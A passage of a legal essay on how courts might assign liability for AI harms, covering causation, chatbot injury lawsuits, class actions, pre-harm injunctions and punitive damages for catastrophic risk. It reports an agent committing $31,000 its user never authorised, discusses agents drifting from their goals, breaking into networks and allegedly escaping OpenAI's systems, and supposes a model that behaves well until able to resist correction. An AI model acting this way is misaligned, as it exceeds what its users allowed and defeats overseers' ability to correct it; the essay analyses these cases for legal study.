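### When someone else does the damage

Many dangers from AI involve a third party who uses a developer's model to commit a crime. But-for causation may be easy to prove, because the crime might have been impossible without the model. Proximate cause is harder to prove. Courts once treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation almost automatically. They now mostly ask whether the crime was foreseeable and whether the defendant had a duty to guard against it.

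*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) is probably the closest precedent to an AI-assisted attack. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate allegedly used in the bomb. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal. It reasoned that the crime was unforeseeable because very few people could build such a complicated bomb. A model that guides someone through every step undermines this reasoning, because it increases the number of people who could succeed. If the developer's own tests had shown this effect, the developer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

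In the *September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge in New York let people hurt on the ground sue the airlines and Boeing. He thought a crash was a foreseeable result of letting hijackers into the cockpit, even if nobody had expected this particular attack. A developer that leaves out a safeguard against misuse is in a similar position, since the safeguard was supposed to prevent that misuse.

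The developer might reply that if its model had refused to help, the criminal would have used a competitor's and the harm would have happened anyway, which would defeat but-for causation. Courts reject this argument when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, and they hold both fire-setters liable. The comparison isn't perfect, because both fires reached the house but the competitor's model played no part in the crime. Judges still have good reason to extend the rule, because otherwise, if every developer were equally careless, each could escape liability by pointing to the others.

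Misuse is most clearly foreseeable when a company has been warned about a particular user. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, victims and their families sued OpenAI. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the shooter's account to the authorities, and that officials responsible for public relations overrode the team. OpenAI disputes this. If the plaintiffs prove it, the company will find it hard to argue that the violence was unforeseeable.

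OpenAI is in a stronger position where it had no such warning. A woman is suing it in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and no duty to warn anyone. She will probably compare OpenAI to the therapist in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), whose patient had told him that he intended to kill a woman. The California Supreme Court held that therapists in that situation must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger. But a therapist treats a limited number of patients and is trained to judge threats, so courts may hesitate to impose the same duty for every ChatGPT conversation. They have more reason to impose it once an employee has read the conversation and raised the alarm.

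The person in between may also be another business, such as a bank that builds a customer service agent on a developer's model. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the developer could still be liable, because courts hold suppliers responsible for defective components. She also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court required manufacturers of ship equipment to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, she argues, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining it on images of child abuse. *DeVries* alone would be weak support for this, because it was a maritime law decision about equipment that needed the dangerous parts to work, and an image generator doesn't need abusive images to work.

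### Rulings in the chatbot cases

Judges in the chatbot injury suits have so far mostly decided whether the cases can proceed. The most important ruling came in *Garcia*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let claims including the mother's wrongful death and consumer protection claims continue, but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

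The ruling also kept Google and the two founders of the chatbot's maker in the case as defendants. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented the mother, Google remained because it had allegedly given the company significant assistance while knowing of the dangers. The case settled in January 2026, before a court decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

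Developers have tried two other general defences. One is Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected it for chatbots. The other is free speech, which is still in dispute in the Florida State case, where a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

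The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability, while the families say it is a defectively designed product. Coordination saves the families from arguing such questions 33 times, but each family must still prove what caused its own relative's death or illness.

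*Lyons v. OpenAI* shows how specific that proof has to be. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026, the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to pause the federal case until the state case was decided. The judge had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, because it concerned the killing and the federal case concerned the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). A jury could find that the same conversations caused one death but not the other, or that OpenAI should have foreseen only one of them.

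### Agents that act without instructions

When an AI agent does something nobody asked for, the developer can't blame a criminal, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised it to contact people, but not to spend that money.

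In the extreme case, which Yao calls "autonomous drift", an agent changes its own intermediate goals without checking with the user. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but not for harm they do on a "frolic" of their own. By analogy, a user shouldn't have to pay once the agent has abandoned the task, and Yao would instead hold the developer liable under strict product liability. When the user sets a broad goal and the agent chooses the means, responsibility depends more on what the user authorised and who controlled the details.

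Some scholars answer the foreseeability problem by describing the risk more generally. A developer may not be able to predict the sponsorship deal, but it knows that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide fault between user and developer. That objection matters less to a bystander, such as a hospital whose network an escaped agent has entered. The hospital mainly needs to show that the developer should have foreseen such break-ins, and each published incident makes that easier. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

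A California statute, AB 316, also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, and the plaintiff must still prove causation.

Yao wants courts to rely on the log of each interaction, which should show where the agent departed from its task. The developer usually holds that log, but a judge can order its disclosure. Bloomberg Law reports that the judge in the California stalking case gave OpenAI a deadline to provide the man's chats to the woman's lawyers. A model's own account of its design is much weaker evidence. Robby Starbuck, who sued Google over its AI, alleged that the company had deliberately built in a bias against him and said he had learned this from the chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge left the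 issue open in July.

### Why nobody sues over $3

Someone who lost $3 wouldn't sue, even with perfect proof of causation, because filing a case in federal court costs about $400. As Judge Richard Posner wrote in *Carnegie v. Household International* (2004), "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The 100 million losses in the invented example would become one claim for $300 million. If the court awarded the lawyers 25% of that, they would earn $75 million, which gives them a strong reason to take the case.

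A federal judge can normally allow a class action for damages only if the questions class members share outweigh those that differ between them. Claims over a hidden $3 charge on every account would easily qualify. Claims over fraud by many criminals using different methods probably wouldn't, because each victim would have to show that AI was involved and that it made the fraud succeed. The fraud victims would also need a legal basis other than negligence, such as a consumer protection statute, because their losses are purely financial.

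In *McLaughlin v. American Tobacco* (2008), smokers sought about $800 billion because cigarette companies had marketed "light" cigarettes as healthier. The Second Circuit refused to let them sue as a class, since people had bought light cigarettes for different reasons. The smokers had proposed to prove their total loss first and divide the money later, but the court rejected this because it would have let individuals recover without proving their own claims. The same method would have solved the problem of the 120 patients, who can show that the chatbot caused 20 illnesses but not which ones.

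A settlement can compensate people who would lose at trial because they can't prove causation. Vietnam veterans blamed a range of illnesses on Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military had sprayed, but couldn't show which illnesses it had caused. In 1984 the manufacturers agreed to settle the veterans' class action for $180 million. The following year, the judge ruled against the veterans who had left the class to sue on their own, because they couldn't prove that the herbicide had made them ill.

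Class actions don't help people who have only faced a risk, because *TransUnion* requires every class member who recovers damages in federal court to have a concrete injury. In *Labcorp v. Davis*, the Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to decide whether a judge can certify a class that includes some uninjured people, but it dismissed the case without deciding the question.

Many companies also require customers to give up class actions and take any dispute to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case about $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. An AI company can use a similar clause against users who lose a few dollars each, but generally not against bystanders, such as the victims of a fraudster or an engineered disease, because they never agreed to its terms.

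Even against users, these clauses don't always work. Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users to arbitrate claims that it had made OpenAI use only its cloud computing, though Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge dismissed their antitrust claim. Children can often cancel their contracts. This may help the mother and two children who, according to Bernard and Hendrix, filed a proposed class action in October 2026 over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

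### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Authors have won far more from an AI developer than any group of people with small or uncertain losses. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated their books to train its model Claude. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a California federal judge gave final approval and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. The deal covered nearly 500,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each.

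The authors had few of the problems other claimants face. Each had a property right in a particular book, and lists of the pirated files showed which books Anthropic had downloaded. The company had made the copies itself, so the harm did not depend on what a criminal or customer did. The same questions about its conduct applied to every book, which made the case suitable for a class action.

Copyright law also sets a range of damages, so the authors didn't have to prove that they had lost any sales. For works registered in time, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 480,000 works, the total could range from $360 million to $72 billion. That risk gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle, even though the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

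Congress could offer similar fixed damages to the owner of every computer that an escaped agent breaks into, because the intrusion is a real injury and often leaves a record. Fixed damages would be much less help to the people who lost $3. They would have enough money at stake to sue, but most still couldn't show which model the fraudster had used.

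## Court orders to stop a danger before it causes harm

When a plaintiff asks for an injunction before anyone is hurt, the judge has to predict whether harm will occur, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what caused a past injury. The plaintiff still needs standing and a claim that the law recognises, usually nuisance, and must show that the harm is likely, imminent and serious enough to justify an order now. For AI, the hard question is whether a judge should act on a low probability of harm if the harm would be serious enough.

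### How likely, and how soon?

English lawyers call an order against a threatened wrong a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". The plaintiff in *Fletcher v. Bealey* made fine paper with water from the River Irwell. Alkali manufacturers a mile and a half upstream had begun heaping up 1,000 tons of chemical waste a month, and he feared that it would eventually seep into the river. Mr Justice Pearson (1885) refused to intervene. He wanted proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial, and was inclined to require proof that it would be irreparable. He thought the manufacturers could keep the liquid out of the river if they took care, and that somebody might find a way to make it harmless before it got there. AI developers can similarly argue that safety research will solve a problem in time, which is a reasonable argument when a model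 is years away but a poor one when it is due for release next month.

In 1928, judges in *Graigola Merthyr Co Ltd v Swansea Corporation* were still quoting an older requirement of "extreme probability of irreparable injury". The Court of Appeal was more flexible in *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), where a man had cut a track into a steep slope and erosion threatened a farmhouse. Lord Justice Russell wrote that "the degree of probability of future injury is not an absolute standard", and that the court should aim at justice between the parties. On this approach, a court considers how serious the damage is likely to be as well as how probable it is.

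The American equivalent is anticipatory nuisance, a claim to stop an activity before it becomes a nuisance. *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance* (Smith, 2005) found that plaintiffs seldom use it because most courts require a reasonable certainty or high probability of harm. Only Alabama and Georgia then had statutes allowing court orders against anticipated nuisances. Smith wanted judges to weigh the probability of an injury together with its size.

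### The landfill at Wilsonville

The strongest American precedent is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical landfill before any disaster had happened. The company had buried cyanide, arsenic, pesticides and other poisons in trenches above an abandoned coal mine, on a site partly inside the village. The village's experts expected the ground to sink and crack, letting the chemicals escape, and thought the chemicals might also react and explode. The company's main expert called such a reaction impossible. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to stop, dig everything up and take it away.

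Some of the court's reasoning would help a plaintiff in an AI case. The court accepted the evidence about an explosion even though the expert couldn't say when it would happen or how large it would be, or write out the chemical reaction. Permits from the state's environmental agency didn't protect the company, because the agency had relied on the company's own inaccurate data. The court also decided that the danger outweighed the country's need for somewhere to put its chemical waste.

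But the court also agreed with the company that an injunction requires a "dangerous probability" of harm, and upheld the order because it found the harm highly probable. The site was also already a nuisance, with fumes, dust and spills in the main street. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the "dangerous probability" standard too strict, and would have accepted a lower probability where the potential harm was more severe. Plaintiffs without evidence this strong tend to lose. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Village of Goodfield v. Jamison* (1989), another village had tried to stop a planned business nearby, and the trial judge refused because the village hadn't proved that the business would be offensive or a nuisance.

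### Orders before trial

A plaintiff who can't wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court required the plaintiff to show that:

- they are likely to win the case
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours them
- the order is in the public interest.

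Environmental groups had persuaded lower courts to restrict the Navy's sonar exercises off California, which they said injured whales. The Ninth Circuit had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm as enough, but the Supreme Court ruled that the harm must be likely. It also thought the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the harm to whales. According to Oyez (2008), an online archive of Supreme Court cases, Justice Breyer would have kept a modified order in place until the Navy published an acceptable environmental study. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that judges had long used a sliding scale, which lets a strong showing on one part of the test make up for a weak showing on another, and that the majority had not abolished it.

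The Ninth Circuit still uses a version of that scale. A plaintiff there can get an order by raising "serious questions" about the merits, rather than showing likely success, if the hardships tip sharply in their favour. They must still show that irreparable harm is likely. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights, complains in *Lower courts make rare remedies run-of-the-mill in environmental litigation* that a trial judge applied the test so loosely that a possibility of harm was enough. Wiese (2022), in *Equity & the Environment*, defends flexibility for a related type of order, which suspends a decision during an appeal. He points out that environmental harm can be irreparable and still be hard to prove in advance. An unprecedented catastrophe can also be both irreparable and hard to prove in advance.

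States differ in how they decide whether to grant an injunction before trial. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a waste site, the California Supreme Court held that if a law expressly allows officials to seek an injunction and they will probably win, the judge should start by presuming that the public's harm outweighs the defendant's. Florida courts presume irreparable harm when the government is enforcing the law to protect public safety, which may help the state's motion against OpenAI. Montana's legislature adopted the stricter *Winter* test in 2023, and the following year the state's Supreme Court lifted an order against new housing laws because the opponents had shown only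 general fears about what might be built.

Private plaintiffs usually also have to put up security, which pays the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For a leading AI developer, a few months' delay could cost billions of dollars, far more than a charity could guarantee. California exempts public bodies from this requirement, but not nonprofits like those suing in San Francisco.

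### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The European laboratory CERN was about to use this 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border to smash particles together at record energies. Sancho and Wagner feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They also warned of strangelets (clumps of exotic matter that might turn the planet into more of the same) and magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles that might start another runaway reaction). CERN's own safety review had found no basis for any concern.

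No statute let the two men challenge the collider itself, so they relied on one that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (District of Hawaii, 2008), because building the collider wasn't a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million towards it, less than 10% of its cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

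Wagner appealed and lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), when the collider had been running at record energies for five months. The judges held that a speculative fear isn't an injury in fact, and that an order against the US government would have made no difference because CERN controlled the collider and wasn't properly before the court.

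European courts didn't stop the experiment either. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because treaties protect CERN from legal proceedings, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent order in a short email without giving reasons. Germany's Constitutional Court turned down a complaint in 2010. It said that a complainant must explain at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster, however large the alleged harm, and that general mistrust of the laws of physics isn't enough.

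### Judging a tiny chance of total loss

None of these courts decided whether the collider was dangerous. Johnson (2009) considers how a judge could have done so in *The Black Hole Case*. He first asks whether a judge can forbid something merely because it is too risky. Judges do this every day when they issue restraining orders against violent partners, but seldom in other cases, partly because police and regulators usually deal with dangerous conduct.

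His best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946). A mining company wanted to remove the pillars of coal that supported a Kentucky mountainside above a railway line. The trial judge refused to stop it, because a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his decision and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also forbid running the trains, since they always carry some risk of death. But the case shows that appeal judges have acted to prevent a disaster they admitted was improbable.

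Johnson doubts that Hand's formula can settle such a case. If the end of humanity is an infinite loss, even a one in a trillion chance is enough to forbid the experiment, and only a chance of exactly zero permits it. Finite numbers are hardly better, because changing the guesses can reverse the result. Judge Richard Posner had valued each life at $50,000 and the research benefits at $250 million a year, and calculated that an earlier collider on Long Island would do $100 million more harm than good. When Johnson changed those guesses to $35,000 and $350 million, the collider's benefits exceeded its harms by $1.1 billion.

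Expert witnesses don't solve the problem, because each had a personal stake, fearing for either their career or their life. The usual tests of scientific evidence don't help much either, because nobody can safely test a theory about black holes that destroy planets, and agreement among particle physicists proves little if the complaint is that they have misjudged their own experiment.

Experts can also be wrong. Johnson uses a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the experts' argument is sound, then

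P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer's experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that their argument contains a serious mistake. If it does, suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. This is a good reason to distrust very small estimates. But the result depends on the chance of catastrophe if the experts are wrong, which nobody can measure either. If that chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100, the overall chance would be only about 1 in 90 million.

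Johnson would have the judge examine the scientists and their reasoning rather than the physics. The judge would ask whether the theory is new or changing quickly, how likely the work is to contain errors, whether loyalty to the group discouraged doubts, and whether the people who declared the project safe had something to gain. CERN does badly on these questions. Twice in under ten years, physicists had abandoned their main argument against a black hole disaster, and everyone who wrote the two most relevant safety papers had ties to CERN. Before the Long Island collider started, four physicists described a risk of up to 1 in 5,000 of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and revised their paper after a critic objected. Johnson wanted a judge to hear the evidence, but he doesn't say that the judge should have stopped CERN.

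Judges could ask an AI developer the same questions. They are used to judging whether a witness has a financial interest or whether managers ignored a warning, and they can order a company to hand over its internal messages. But the answers would indicate how far to trust the developer's reassurances, not how dangerous its model is. Almost any ambitious research group is close-knit and works with new theories, so this method could make many harmless projects look suspicious.

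### Probability alone, or probability times size?

In the invented example, a judge who follows the *Wilsonville* majority or *Winter* would refuse any order, whether the damage were $10 trillion or a thousand times that, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is neither highly probable nor likely. A judge who follows Justice Ryan or Smith would instead compare the expected harm with the cost of an order.

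As before, the release is worth $500 million to the developer, or $300 million if it buys the $200 million precaution. The table shows the benefits minus the expected harm, including the $3 losses.

| What the judge orders | Net value if outsiders gain nothing | Net value if outsiders gain $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$800 million | +$200 million |
| The precaution before release | −$500 million | +$500 million |
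| No release | $0 | $0 |

If only the developer benefits from the release, the judge should block it. If outsiders would gain $1 billion from it, blocking it would be worse than doing nothing, and the best order is to require the precaution. The danger is large enough to justify an order in both cases, but which order is best depends on how much outsiders gain.

One objection to this approach is that anyone can invent a catastrophe. Johnson shows that, under one method of valuing future lives, human extinction would cost $3.87 septillion, so even a one in a trillion chance of it would outweigh $3 trillion of benefits. He worries that judges who always choose caution would let frivolous objectors halt any research too complicated for a layperson to follow. Defendants can also invoke catastrophe to justify their work. Stephen Hawking claimed that the collider was vital to the survival of the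 human race, and an AI developer could say that its next model might prevent a pandemic.

The German court's answer seems right, though in AI cases courts should probably require more than a conceivable link. A judge could require evidence about the particular model, such as the developer's own test results, before considering the size of the harm. General forecasts like those the nonprofits quote wouldn't qualify. Once the plaintiff has that evidence, the more serious the harm, the lower the probability they should have to prove.

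A harder objection is that delay loses benefits. If a model would speed up the search for a cancer drug, some patients will die because a judge delayed its release. Still, a developer can release a model a few months late, whereas nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. This supports short orders that give the parties time to gather evidence, but it supports a permanent ban much less.

### What a judge could order and supervise

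An injunction has to describe in reasonable detail what it requires, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. This is another reason to order specific outside tests rather than proof that a model is safe or aligned.

Judges are also reluctant to close large businesses. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that dust from a cement plant was damaging nearby homes, but let the plant keep running if it paid the neighbours. The plant had cost $45 million and employed more than 300 people. A dissenting judge would have ordered it to close in 18 months unless it had fixed the problem. Such an order suits AI better than payment because it pressures the developer to find a safeguard and ends once the developer has found one.

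A judge who doesn't know which safeguards work can order a study of them. In *Renken v. Harvey Aluminum* (1963), a case about fumes that damaged orchards, a federal court in Oregon had the plaintiffs study, at the company's expense, how factories around the world controlled their emissions. A judge could similarly make a developer pay for an independent study of how its rivals prevent misuse, and appoint an expert to check that the developer adopts the best methods. Training would be harder to supervise because it takes place inside the company and may change from day to day. The expert would need access to the developer's computers and records, under strict rules to protect trade secrets.

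### Will the order come in time?

Ordinary litigation is far too slow to stop a danger before it causes harm. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) gives the example of the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper sued in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from a decision. In the first months of 2026, while the parties argued about output logs and the questioning of an expert, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion.

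Wilf-Townsend argues that delay also changes who wins, because by the time a judge rules, so many businesses and investors depend on the technology that the judge will be reluctant to disrupt it. Delay creates a further problem for safety claims, because a model looks safe after millions of people have used it for a year without disaster, even though that is very weak evidence. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still get through a given year without one 99% of the time.

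Preliminary injunctions are the main exception to the slowness of litigation. Wilf-Townsend notes that Anthropic quickly obtained one against the Defense Department's attempt to label it a supply chain risk. But that dispute concerned something the government had already done, which is easier to judge quickly than what a model might do. According to Johnson, a judge can hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction ten days after the defendant receives notice, which leaves little time to learn how a frontier model works. Florida's motion against OpenAI had been pending for about seven weeks by mid-November.

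A judge could deal with part of this by issuing a brief order that only preserves the status quo and setting an early trial on a single question, such as whether one safeguard works. Wilf-Townsend wants judges to value speed more when a field is changing this fast, and wants legislators to consider clear rules and outside auditors so that less depends on private lawsuits.

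## Catastrophes too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it owes, and a large enough catastrophe would make any company judgment-proof. Suppose the developer in the invented example is worth $500 billion. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, so even if every victim sued and won, they would collect only 5% of their losses. Before the release, the developer faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500 billion, an expected cost of $50 million, while the expected loss to everyone is $1 billion.

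The $200 million precaution would halve the risk, preventing $500 million of expected loss, but it would reduce a strictly liable developer's expected damages by only $25 million. Under negligence the reduction would be $50 million, because a developer that has taken due care owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. That is still only a quarter of the precaution's cost. The company would have to be worth $2 trillion under negligence, or $4 trillion under strict liability, for the threat of damages to justify the expense.

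Even these figures probably overstate how much liability could recover. Much of an AI company's value is profit that investors expect in future, and little of that value would survive the catastrophe. A developer can also put a risky project into a subsidiary that owns very little. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause also have too little reason to insure themselves, since part of the premium would cover losses that they would otherwise leave to their victims.

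### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could be compensated. He therefore wants courts to collect damages for that risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller accident that leaves the courts working and the company solvent. The developer would pay for the harm it did, plus punitive damages for the risk that the same conduct would cause much greater harm.

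In the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The expected number of deaths is 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion, nearly all of it from the risk of extinction.

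In the running example, the developer's own assets cover $50 million of the $1 billion expected loss, leaving $950 million uncovered. Suppose the release is also expected to cause 0.1 payable accidents, or one for every ten such releases. Dividing the $950 million by 0.1 gives punitive damages of $9.5 billion per accident, which a $500 billion company could pay.

If the precaution halves both risks, it now saves the developer $475 million in expected punitive damages, in addition to the $25 million from before. The $500 million total equals the precaution's value to society in preventing catastrophe, so the developer would buy it.

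But precautions don't always reduce both risks equally. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice may prevent many lawsuits without making an engineered pandemic any less likely. In a reply to readers of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil said courts should look at the most cost-effective measures the developer could have taken against the accident that occurred. Punitive damages would be available only to the extent that those measures would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

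Economists would call that relationship an elasticity. Let e be the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce payable accidents by 1%. For a single kind of accident, a simple version of the rule is

D = e × U / N,

where D is the punitive damages for each accident, U is the uncovered expected loss and N is the expected number of payable accidents. If e is 1, the developer pays $9.5 billion per accident, as before. If e is 0.2, it pays $1.9 billion, and if e is 0, it pays no punitive damages at all. Without this adjustment, a developer could save $9.5 billion for each accident it prevented, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely.

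The adjustment gives the developer less reason to call off a release that is too dangerous even with good precautions. When e is 0.2, the expected punitive damages for the whole release fall from $950 million to $190 million. A court could partly avoid this if there were several kinds of payable accident. Suppose that half of the expected accidents are failed attempts to make a pathogen with the model's help, and the other half are cases of bad medical advice. Charging $19 billion for each failed attempt and nothing extra for the medical cases would still collect $950 million on average, and would concentrate the charge on the accidents where it does the most good.

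### When no smaller accident comes first

The scheme works only if the developer is reasonably likely to cause an accident it can pay for. If the developer in the example had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, punitive damages would have to be $950 billion, which would make the developer judgment-proof again. It could pay the required damages only if the chance were at least about 1 in 500.

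Weil accepts this. He told a worried reader that his framework can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones, and that he wasn't sure any politically viable policy would do much about the rest. How serious this limit is depends on the danger. Agents allegedly escaped from OpenAI's systems in July 2026, which suggests that there may be some warning before developers lose control of their models. But a model that behaved well until it was capable enough to resist correction would give no warning, and neither would a terrorist who succeeded at the first attempt.

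Developers might also work hard to eliminate the warning accidents and do little about the catastrophe. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Weil would address it by giving the elasticity heavy weight in the formula. This works in theory, but somebody has to estimate the elasticity, and the developer will know far more about its safeguards than the court. The developer could also settle a revealing case quietly before a jury considers punitive damages. A duty to report serious incidents to a regulator would make that harder.

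Juries would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, with expert witnesses on each side. Weil thinks large errors are tolerable as long as they aren't biased, because a developer's decisions depend on what it expects to pay on average. He also warns juries not to read too much into the accident itself, since they have to judge what the developer should have believed when it released the model.

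But the errors would cancel out only if the developer could pay the highest awards. If a jury in the example put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million, it would award $95 million. If it put the chance at 1 in 100, it would award $950 billion, but the plaintiffs could collect at most $500 billion. The developer's limited assets would reduce what it pays when juries overestimate the risk but not when they underestimate it, so the average payment would be too low. Actual estimates of AI risk vary this much.

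### Limits on punitive damages

Existing law would not allow the award. Weil points out that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, not just ordinary carelessness, and that no court has based them on harm that never happened. He thinks judges have the power to change both rules, though not for AI alone, and that legislation is more likely.

The US Constitution's limit on punitive damages is harder to get around. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver who caused a fatal crash, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Utah courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated the insurer's right to due process, and that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. The Utah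 Supreme Court had reasoned that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, which resembles Weil's argument for collecting large damages when the chance arises. The Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the couple suffered.

If the payable accident in the example does $100 million of harm, punitive damages of $9.5 billion would be 95 times that amount. At a ratio of nine to one, the court could award at most $900 million, less than a tenth of what the formula requires.

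The Supreme Court lets judges consider potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. But under *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), brought by a smoker's widow, the potential harm has to be harm to the plaintiff. A jury can consider danger to other people when deciding how badly the defendant behaved, but can't punish the defendant for injuring them. This is a serious problem for Weil, because nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt wouldn't be a party to the lawsuit over the smaller accident. If the uncovered $950 million were spread evenly over 340 million Americans, each plaintiff's share would be about $2.80.

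A statute can't override these decisions, but it could be written to fit them better. Courts have been more tolerant when a legislature fixes a penalty in advance. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a passenger 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to one. A legislature could also have the developer pay the $9.5 billion to the state, which represents everyone who was at risk, instead of to the few people hurt in the accident. The developer would then argue that the charge was an excessive fine, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. That argument seems easier for the state to answer than the one Weil's plaintiffs would face under *Philip Morris*.

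### Strict liability for dangerous activities

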